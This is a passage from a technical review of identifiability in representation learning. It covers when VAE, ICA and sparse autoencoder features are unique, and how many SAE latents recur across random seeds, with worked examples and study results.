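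These numbers come from an idealised model with optimal settings, and Kalinin cautions that trained encoders need not reach the same arrangements. He also warns against reading an aligned axis as a separate factor, because it can be more efficient to encode a class distinction on a coordinate that already carries continuous variation than to use another coordinate. For instance, one half of a coordinate might hold zeros of increasing slant, and the other half might hold ones.

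### The data cannot single out the true factors

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that VAEs could learn disentangled codes, in which each coordinate represents one of the factors that generated the data. They proposed a series of training objectives, including the β-VAE's. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no such method can succeed without further assumptions.

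For any prior that has a density and makes two or more coordinates independent, Gaussian or not, a theorem guarantees that infinitely many invertible maps h leave the distribution of the codes unchanged, even though every coordinate of h(z) depends on every coordinate of the original code z. A decoder that receives h(z) and first undoes h generates exactly the same data, so even unlimited data cannot show whether z or h(z) contains the true factors.

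For a prior that is uniform between 0 and 1 in each coordinate, we can build such a map from the Gaussian case. We convert each coordinate to the Gaussian value with the same percentile, rotate, and convert back. The code (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91) after a rotation of 45 degrees, and finally (0.82, 0.18). Over the whole dataset, the new coordinates are again uniform and independent, but each mixes the old ones.

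Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets with known factors. The random seed and the hyperparameters (settings such as β) affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of objective did. Models with poor hyperparameters and a lucky seed often scored higher than models with good hyperparameters and an unlucky seed, and the team found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The models date from the late 2010s, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the theorem doesn't depend on the architecture.

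The theorem is compatible with the result about diagonal posteriors because it concerns what the data can determine, whereas a diagonal posterior favors some of the equivalent codes during training. This leads to the true factors only if each factor changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others, which may be the case for some datasets. Among restarts of the same β-VAE on dSprites, Rolínek and colleagues found higher disentanglement scores in the runs whose decoder columns were closer to perpendicular. Part of the seed's effect may therefore come from how close each run gets to alignment.

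### Independent sources under linear mixing

To rule out the alternative codes, we must restrict the decoder, the distribution of the factors, or both. Independent component analysis (ICA) restricts both. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture x = Ms of independent sources s, and searches for a linear map that makes the coordinates independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that, if at most one source is Gaussian, this determines the sources up to their order, sign and scale. The uniform example above does not contradict this result, because its map is not linear.

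ICA usually begins by whitening the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each unit variance. This leaves only a rotation or reflection to find. ICA chooses it by maximising a contrast function, which measures how far the coordinates are from Gaussian. This works because a mixture of independent sources is generally closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves.

Excess kurtosis, which is mean(y⁴) − 3 for a centred coordinate with unit variance, is a simple measure of this kind. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If two independent sources both have excess kurtosis κ, then a coordinate at an angle θ to the first source has

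κ (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

For uniform sources, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along the true axes and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so ICA can identify the true axes. For Gaussian sources, it is 0 at every angle. A different contrast function wouldn't help, because rotating the Gaussian data leaves its distribution unchanged. If only two of many sources are Gaussian, ICA still can't determine the axes in the plane of those two.

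This is a problem for VAEs, because the prior pushes their codes towards a Gaussian, the one distribution whose axes ICA cannot determine. In practice the codes are often not Gaussian. Kalinin points out that separate clusters can also have zero mean and unit variance, as the prior does. But the more closely the codes match the prior, the less information they contain for choosing the axes with ICA.

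### An observed label can replace linearity

With a nonlinear decoder, independence is no longer enough to determine the coordinates, as the uniform example shows. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) restores identifiability by using a second variable u that is observed along with each input, such as a class label, the time of a measurement, or the previous data point in a series. The paper assumes that the factors are independent for every fixed value of u and that their distributions change with u.

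To see why this helps, suppose two Gaussian factors are recorded over two equally long periods, with variances of 4 and 1 in the first period and 1 and 4 in the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as before, gives the new coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The covariance of the rotated coordinates is half the difference between the two variances, (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2. It is −1.5 in the first period and +1.5 in the second. Over the whole recording these values cancel, so the rotated coordinates are uncorrelated. If we know which period each data point comes from, we can see that the rotated coordinates are dependent and the original ones are not.

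In the general model, the distribution of each factor belongs to an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. A fixed number k of functions of the factor, called sufficient statistics, describe it. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with u, these are z and z², so k = 2. The decoder can be any nonlinear function that never maps two codes to the same output. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that two models with the same distribution of data for every u then have codes related by

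T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where T and T̃ collect the sufficient statistics of all the factors in the two models, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. For n factors, the proof needs at least nk + 1 different values of u whose effects on the distributions are sufficiently varied. With five factors and k = 2, that means 11 values.

The matrix A can still mix the factors. Under mild smoothness conditions, it reduces to a reordering if k is at least 2, or if k is 1 and the single statistic is not monotonic, as with a Gaussian of fixed mean and changing variance. Runs can then differ only in the order of the coordinates and in a separate nonlinear rescaling of each one, like the earlier change from slant to its cube. A label attached to a single coordinate could therefore still be moved to the matching coordinate in another run.

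Gaussian factors are an exception when u changes only their means, because A then cannot be reduced to a reordering. Suppose that both variances in the example stay at 1 and only the means shift between the periods. The covariance of the rotated coordinates is then zero within each period, so knowing the period doesn't reveal the axes. A class label is therefore sufficient only if it changes the factors' distributions in the right way.

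Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with five factors, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 points, and used the segment number as u. They paired each learned coordinate with the true factor it matched best and averaged the correlations. Their model, the iVAE, scored above 0.95. A standard VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TC-VAE, which penalises dependence between coordinates, failed to recover the factors. The data satisfied the assumptions by design, so the result supports the theory but is little evidence of how the method performs on data whose factors are unknown.

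Training adds a further condition, because a VAE is guaranteed to find the right solution with unlimited data only if its posteriors can match the true ones exactly. The diagonal posteriors in these experiments may not be able to. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew the published version's claim that the theorem covers discrete data, after finding an error in the proof.

### Decoders that nearly preserve distances

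Nelson and colleagues restrict the decoder instead and need no second variable. Their condition concerns how much the decoder can stretch or squeeze small distances. For nearby codes z and z′, there must be some L ≥ 0 such that

||z − z′|| / (1 + L) ≤ ||g(z) − g(z′)|| ≤ (1 + L) ||z − z′||.

A function with this property is locally bi-Lipschitz. With L = 0 it preserves all small distances exactly, and with L = 1 it can at most double or halve them.

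Suppose that two runs have different codes but produce the same output for every input. We can pass from the first code to the second by decoding with g and then inverting the second decoder g′. Each of these two steps changes distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so the combined map changes them by at most (1 + L)². According to a theorem from geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which must be a rigid map. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the two codes agree, after the best rigid map, to within

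ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the set of codes, and c is a constant that depends only on the number of coordinates. The less the decoders distort distances, the closer the codes from two runs are to being pure rotations of each other.

The bound is very loose. With three coordinates, c is about 18.8. If the decoder distorts small distances by at most 1 per cent, ε is 2.7 times the diameter of the cloud, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing ε to a tenth of the diameter would require an L of about 0.000014. A trained decoder can't be expected to come that close, so the theorem explains why runs might differ by a near-rotation but doesn't predict how close to a rotation the difference will be.

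The MNIST experiment described earlier, with two-coordinate autoencoders, tests the trend. Its decoders had three layers with orthogonal weights and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by an adjustable α, so 1 + L is at most 1/α³, or 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. Nelson and colleagues trained ten pairs for each of six values of α, dropped 11 of the 60 pairs because they had converged poorly, and estimated L at 1,000 codes per decoder. The disagreement between runs was consistent with the curve a√(L + L²) + b. Because they fitted both a and b to the results, the match supports the shape of the relation but not the size of the bound.

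The theorem also requires the codes to fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the codes form two separate clusters, a second run could rotate one cluster but not the other. Distances within each cluster would stay the same, but no single rotation would align the two runs. This could plausibly happen with data that has distinct classes, such as digits. Nelson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate autoencoder for each digit and saw a similar pattern, which suggests that the classes were not a major source of disagreement in that setting.

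L is hard to check in large networks, which Nelson and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They cite earlier evidence that weight decay (an L2 penalty) and other common regularisers push networks towards preserving distances.

### From a rotation to order and sign

Their second theorem adds ICA. Suppose that two codes agree to within ε after the best linear map. If each code is whitened and then rotated by ICA, without reference to the other, the results agree up to order and sign to within

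ε′ = Kε + K′ε².

For small ε, the error grows roughly in proportion to ε. The constants K and K′ depend on the contrast function and on the variances of the code, and they become large when some direction has very little variance. Their denominators also contain the curvature of the contrast function at its maximum. For a Gaussian code, the contrast function is the same at every angle, so its curvature is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. When the code is nearly Gaussian, a small difference between two runs can rotate the chosen axes by a large angle.

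In trained networks, ICA removed only part of the rotation. For the two ResNet-18 classifiers described earlier, applying ICA to each network separately before matching order and sign lowered the error from 0.382 to 0.312 of the diameter. That is 40 per cent of the improvement from the best rigid map, which is found by comparing the two codes directly. The figure was 25 per cent for a pair of small language models (Pythia-160M) and nearly 60 per cent for masked autoencoders, which reconstruct partly hidden images. All these errors come from the networks' training data, so they may be lower than on new inputs.

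### Does ICA find the factors behind the data?

A third theorem extends the result from agreement between runs to agreement with the true factors. It requires assumptions that the first two don't: the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the process turning them into data is itself bi-Lipschitz, and the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square that moves sideways across a black image. A small step changes a thin strip of pixels at the left edge and another at the right, and their size doesn't depend on the square's position. Equal steps in position are therefore equal steps along the curve of images. If the square's size also varies, the same step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one. If the half-width ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, the process is bi-Lipschitz only with 1 + L = √(0.4/0.1) = 2. Even this toy process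 is far outside the range in which the bound is informative.

ICA nevertheless did well on synthetic images. Nelson and colleagues applied it to the codes of plain autoencoders trained on four datasets with known factors. The table gives the modularity of the codes, a score that is 1 when each coordinate carries information about only one factor.

| Method | Shapes3D (simple rendered shapes) | Falcor3D (rendered living room) | Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | MPI3D (photographs of a robot) |
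|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On the three rendered datasets, most of the gap between the plain autoencoder and the specialised models evidently came from the choice of axes, since applying ICA after training closed it. On the photographs, ICA made almost no difference. The scores are also a best case, because Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to select the best weight decay, the only setting they varied. The experiment therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a model without labels, which Locatello and colleagues raised.

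In a larger test, Nelson and colleagues used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists use such images to see the effects of disabling a gene, but images from different experiments also differ for technical reasons, such as the microscope used. They trained classifiers to tell treated cells from untreated ones on 80 per cent of the sample plates and tested them on the rest. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated sample above a random untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

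The classifiers were built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they are sensitive to the choice of axes. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original code, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Replacing the ICA rotation with a random one gave 0.679. Across all six genes tested, ICA scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than the random rotation and 0.004 to 0.025 higher than whitening alone. A random rotation keeps all the information in the code, so ICA's advantage over it must come from the axes. But all the comparisons use a single trained model, so they do not test whether ICA would find the same axes in a second run.

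## How many features do sparse autoencoders share across random seeds?

Training pushes every coordinate of a sparse autoencoder towards being zero for most inputs and large for a few. A coordinate like this is very far from Gaussian, which is the property ICA searches for.

Many SAEs do this with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all activations, times a constant, to the reconstruction loss. A rotation doesn't change the squared length of a code, but it does change this sum. The code (1, 0) has an absolute sum of 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees it is (0.71, −0.71), with an absolute sum of 1.41. A matching decoder produces the same reconstruction from both, so the total loss is lower with the original axes. (This requires decoder directions of fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder.)

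TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. Instead, they keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, a TopK SAE can use the code (1, 0) but not (0.71, −0.71), which has two nonzero activations.

The data determine which axes give the lower penalty. Suppose that every input contains one or both of two features, always with strength 1. The code (1, 1) has an absolute sum of 2, and the rotation turns it into (1.41, 0). With the original axes, the penalty is 1 for inputs with one feature and 2 for inputs with both. With the rotated axes, it is 1.41 for every input. The original axes give a lower average penalty only if fewer than 41 per cent of inputs contain both features. Above that, the average penalty is lower with the rotated axes, which represent the pair with a single latent.

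### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

SAEs for language models usually have more latents than the activations have dimensions, which creates a new ambiguity because one input can have several equally sparse codes. Take three decoder directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The input (2, 1) equals 2d₁ + d₂ and also d₁ + 1.41d₃. Both codes have two active latents and no reconstruction error, so the objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't distinguish them. An L1 penalty favors the second code, because its absolute values sum to 2.41 instead of 3.

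The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent directions. Here it is 3, because d₁ + d₂ − 1.41d₃ = 0. If two different codes with at most k active latents each produce the same output, the decoder maps their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. This can't happen if the spark is greater than 2k, so each output then has only one such code. For activations with 768 dimensions and k = 40, the spark must exceed 80, which is true of almost every randomly drawn dictionary.

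When the dictionary is known, the spark condition guarantees a unique code. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, with enough varied samples, the dictionary is also unique up to the order and scale of its directions. They assume that each sample is an exact combination of at most k directions from a dictionary with a spark above 2k. The result covers alternative dictionaries of the same size that reconstruct every sample with k-sparse codes.

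The proof uses the fact that all inputs with the same k active directions lie in one k-dimensional subspace. A second dictionary that also uses only k directions at a time must reproduce each of these subspaces. Two subspaces with exactly one direction in common intersect in a line, which identifies that direction.

For randomly drawn codes, k + 1 samples for every possible set of k directions are enough. With 10 directions and k = 2, there are 45 sets, so 135 samples are enough. With 4,096 directions and k = 40, the same calculation gives about 10⁹⁸ samples. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments suggest less data is needed, at least when the dictionary is only moderately wider than the data. Their theorem also applies only once an algorithm has found an exact sparse solution, and it doesn't establish whether training will find one.

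### Do network activations meet the conditions?

SAEs don't reconstruct language-model activations exactly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on the small language model Pythia-160M and found a mean squared error of 0.166 for activations scaled to unit length. Some of this error may come from features too rare to get their own latent, and some from activity that isn't sparse.

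Features may also occur together too regularly. A text about potatoes is also a text about food, so a potato latent with direction p is active only when the food latent with direction f is. If their activations are zₚ and z_f, then

z_f f + zₚ p = (z_f + λzₚ) f + zₚ (p − λf)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides use the same number of latents, and each latent is active on the same inputs as before, but the potato direction has changed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this identity to explain why directions are not strictly unique when features form a hierarchy.

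Some structure in the activations may not consist of separate directions. Nelson and colleagues picture the activations as a curved surface that an SAE approximates with flat patches. Two runs could cover the same surface with different patches.

### Uniqueness theorems for SAEs

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 adapt the classical theory to SAEs. The most direct adaptation concerns a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that the dictionary of such an SAE must have a spark greater than 2k, so its features are unique up to order and scale. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) adds that the activations must be sufficiently diverse.

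Researchers don't know how many features a language model has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a theorem that doesn't require knowing this number. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features behind the data if each input contains only a few of them and some further conditions hold. Peng and colleagues also compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that the activations are exact k-sparse combinations of a well-behaved dictionary and that every combination of k features occurs in enough variety. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that also reproduces the activations exactly must use at least 2k latents for some inputs.

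*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can fully recover the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. SAEs with 40 active latents per input are far from this limit.

The spark is also hard to compute, because it involves every small set of directions in the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues replace it with a condition on combinations of latents that occur in the data. For each pair of inputs, they require the decoder to roughly preserve the length of every code built from the latents active for either input. They also assume that no two features always occur together and that the activations vary enough. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign, within some error. That error goes to zero as the reconstruction error does, but the reconstruction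 errors of real SAEs are not close to zero.

Two runs can differ even on data that fit the theory. The same paper describes a test on noiseless data generated from 4,096 random directions. The SAEs allowed negative activations because the true codes contained them. After matching, the decoder directions of two runs had a mean cosine of 0.935, but the overlap between their active latents was only 0.487, measured as the number of matched latents active in both runs for an input divided by the number active in either.

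The overlap rose to 0.914 when a standard sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries. The dictionaries therefore nearly determined the codes, but the SAEs' encoders, which only apply a linear layer and keep the k largest activations, failed to find them.

### Two seeds, the same text

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports the best-known measurement on real activations. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

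To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired their latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired encoder rows, then paired them again using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents.

The pairs formed two groups, one with high cosine similarity and one with low. When the encoder and decoder pairings gave a latent the same partner, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, compared with 0.33 when the partners differed. Using each latent's nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one pairing barely changed the shared fraction.

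A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero. But it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A decoder direction midway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it could pass as a match for either. The threshold can also reject a pair of latents that are active on the same inputs. If the food and potato directions are perpendicular, the change with λ = 1.1 gives a new potato direction whose cosine with the old one is 0.67, just below the threshold.

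Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds and compared each of the nine with the other eight. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no shared counterpart in any of the others.

The fraction of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of a match in each new run, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched after eight comparisons, so latents evidently differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the unmatched fraction significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation, and a study by Gerasimov and colleagues uses 96.

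Many unmatched latents looked meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested whether the explanation predicted when the latent was active. Guessing would score 0.5. The explanation for one latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, even though the latent's cosine similarity with the closest latent in the other run was only 0.10. But on average, latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations.

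### Effects of size, sparsity and architecture

The shared fraction was lower for a larger model. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent of their features. Both the language model and the width differ from the Pythia experiment, so this comparison doesn't show which of them matters. But Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs of different widths on Pythia-160M, and the wider ones shared a smaller fraction of their features.

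The overlap also fell as k increased, which is consistent with the uniqueness theory, where a larger k requires a larger spark. Longer training increased the overlap. In Pythia-160M, the overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

On GPT-2, standard ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between seeds, but they used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents.

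Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the SAE loss. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces another among the k largest. The example with three directions in a plane suggests another reason. When two codes have the same number of active latents and the same reconstruction, their L1 penalties can still differ, but the TopK objective is the same for both.

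### The shared fraction falls while the number of matches grows

Peng and colleagues trained pairs of TopK SAEs at each of three widths, using different seeds for the two SAEs in a pair. They trained on text embeddings from gemini-embedding-2, which turns each text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers, rather than on the internal activations of a language model. The table shows how many latents had a counterpart in the other run with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

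| Latents | k | Matched latents | Matched fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The fraction of latents that match falls with width, as it did for Paulo and Belrose, but the number that match increases 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, whereas Peng and colleagues see promise in making them larger. The fraction matters for judging whether a latent picked at random from a wide SAE will recur. The number matters more for finding as many reproducible features as possible, and the widest SAEs had the most.

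Peng and colleagues have a theory that predicts both trends. They assume that the embeddings are sparse combinations of true features, some common and some rare. An SAE with m latents and a suitable k has a low reconstruction error only if it represents the most common features accurately. Their theorem guarantees this for every feature that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C T(m),

where pᵢ is the fraction of inputs that contain feature i, T(m) is the sum of these fractions over all features after the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee doesn't depend on the seed, so two good runs of the same width must share these features.

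A wider SAE leaves out fewer features, which lowers the threshold and lets more features qualify. If the frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows in proportion to √m. An SAE that is 64 times as wide then has 8 times as many guaranteed features, but they make up a smaller fraction of its latents. Simulated SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

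Features also recurred across SAEs of different widths. Peng and colleagues found that 72.6 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, with 8,192 to 131,072 latents. The figure was 72.7 per cent for the 4,096-latent SAE from the second seed, so the share of latents that recur at every width hardly depends on the seed.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of width. The first two rows have the same k, but k doubles in the third, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k reduces overlap. All three pairs trained for one million steps. The average latent is active on k/m of the inputs, which is 1 in 16 for the narrowest SAE and 1 in 512 for the widest, so the latents of the widest SAE had, on average, 1/32 as many inputs to learn from.

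### Reconstruction converges first

The amount of training can affect how many features SAEs share across seeds long after the reconstruction loss has stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. By epoch 20, the reconstruction loss had levelled off, but the dictionaries from different seeds were no more similar than random ones.

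The measure was the mean maximum cosine, which is the average cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar one in the other dictionary. For TopK SAEs, it kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

As with the linear autoencoders trained with unequal penalties, a flat loss curve says little about whether another run would find the same directions.

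Stopping training too early may therefore explain some of the disagreement in other studies and some of the effect of width. On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu trained SAEs with widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective dimension of the activations. There seemed to be a limit on how wide a stable SAE could be, but it disappeared with enough training, and average agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value at every width. This doesn't contradict the falling fractions of matched latents, because an average can hide a group of latents that never match. Longer training didn't make the dictionaries identical, since agreement on the arithmetic model levelled off at 0.73.

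High agreement early in training can also be misleading. SAE training often resets latents that are never active. In Liu's experiment, these resets raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the mean later fell below that of SAEs trained without resets.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies use different activations, dictionary sizes and measures of agreement.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
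|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward layer | 32,768 | Same partner in encoder and decoder pairings, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | 131,072 | Same rule | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,096 | Mean decoder cosine after matching | 0.813 |
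| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,096 | Overlap of active latents | 0.398 |

The figures of 42 and 54.5 per cent come from dictionaries of the same width and use the same cosine threshold of 0.7, but the matching rule behind the second figure is more lenient. It leaves out the encoder and uses the pairing with the most matches above the threshold. Paulo and Belrose chose the pairings with the highest average cosine and then applied the threshold. Under the more lenient rule, their 42 per cent could only have stayed the same or risen. The remaining gap could come from differences in the activations, k or the length of training.

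A mean cosine can't be converted into a percentage of shared features. With a mean of 0.81, all latents pass a threshold of 0.7 if every pair has the same cosine, but only half pass if half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.62. Another problem with the mean maximum cosine is that several latents can have the same nearest neighbour. Its value for random dictionaries also depends on the number of dimensions and latents, which is why Liu reports results as multiples of that value.

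The figure can change even within one project. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported 53 per cent for a pair of SAEs, while the paper reports 42 per cent for a pair with the same width, layer and number of training tokens. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Trends within a study, such as the decline with width, are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

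The last two rows of the table describe the same pairs of SAEs. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same one can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents. Their Pythia SAEs showed a similar gap, with a mean cosine of 0.813 between matched directions but an overlap of only 0.398 between active latents. With 40 active latents per input, about 23 are active in both runs, and each run has about 17 whose counterparts in the other run are inactive. A latent can therefore have a close match in another dictionary and still respond to different inputs than its match does.

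## What are the features that fail to recur?

About a third of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had no counterpart in any other run, although some of them looked meaningful. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each may be true of some of these latents.

Some features may fail to recur because their latents were not fully trained. A latent starts in a random direction, and training may stop before that direction settles, or the latent may never learn anything useful. If this explanation is right, longer training should make unmatched latents rarer, removing them should do little harm, and their directions should show no pattern that recurs between runs.

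Another possibility is that the latent represents a real feature that other runs missed. If the activations contain more features than the dictionary has latents, each run has to leave some out. A feature missed this way should appear in some of the other runs, and more reliably in wider dictionaries.

The runs may also have learned different axes for the same part of the activation space, as linear autoencoders do for the whole code. Then no single direction would recur, but the subspace the directions span would. Longer training wouldn't make the directions match, because the loss is about the same for either set of axes.

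### How often does a latent come back?

Comparing two runs cannot distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that never recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 activations from GPT-2, a small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and was trained on the same 1 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

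They took one run as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents as

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95,

where Xᵢ is the number of other runs that contain at least one latent whose decoder cosine with latent i is 0.7 or more. They call a latent unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than 4 of the 95 runs. A stable latent has a p̂ᵢ of at least 0.95, or a match in 91 runs or more. Under this rule, several latents can match the same one in another run, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matches.

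By this measure, 52.2 per cent of the latents were stable and 9.8 per cent unstable. (Another table in the paper gives 44.7 and 8.0 per cent for what seems to be the same setting.) The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so the remaining 38 per cent must recur, on average, in roughly six runs out of ten.

This middle group matters for interpreting the results. In a comparison of two runs, about 25 per cent of the latents would have no match, and fewer than half of these would be unstable as Gerasimov and colleagues define the term. Most of the others would be latents that recur in many runs but happened to be absent from the other run, as we would expect of missed features. The experiments below mainly compare the two extremes, so they provide little evidence about this group.

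### What do unstable latents do?

Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also tend to respond to the spelling of words. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write explanations of the latents and kept those that predicted activations well. Typical unstable latents responded to words beginning with "Tor" or containing "cran". Typical stable ones responded to the phrase "so as to" or to reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy using only the explanations.

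A tendency to respond to word fragments could be a sign of missed features, since there are many fragments and a run may have room for only some of them. The anchor run had about 1,600 unstable latents. If every run drew that many at random from a common pool, the pool would need at least 32,000 features to keep the chance of recurrence below 5 per cent. That pool would be twice the size of the dictionary, which is large but possible.

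To measure how much the latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than offsets the stable latents' higher frequency (4 × 0.18 is 0.72, compared with 0.44). Removing the unstable latents hardly lowered the explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces, while removing the fewer stable latents lowered it considerably. When the team fed the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's next-token predictions showed the same contrast.

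The effect is small, as we would expect if training were incomplete, but unstable latents do not seem entirely useless. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from recurring latents and trained it briefly, some latents moved towards directions that recur less often, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

### Some unstable latents seem very important

The masking experiment averages over many latents, and the most important ones can behave differently. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed latents one at a time and ranked their importance by the resulting increase in next-token loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Importance and recurrence were still weakly positively correlated over the whole dictionary,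 so the opposite pattern appears mainly at the top of the ranking.

Delisle and Tan trace it to massive activations, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions and on a few tokens. Because of them, 97 per cent of the variance in the GPT-2 activations lies along a single direction v. One latent pointing along v could reconstruct this part, but so could two latents tilted away from it by the same angle θ:

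d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u, d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. When both latents are equally active, their u parts cancel, and the sum points exactly along v. Another run can produce a pair that also sums to v's direction but uses a different u. At θ = 75 degrees, the decoder cosines between two such runs can be as low as 0.07.

The cancellation also makes each latent look important. If the activation is a·v, removing one latent leaves a squared error of 3.7a², because nothing cancels the u part of the other, while removing both leaves an error of a².

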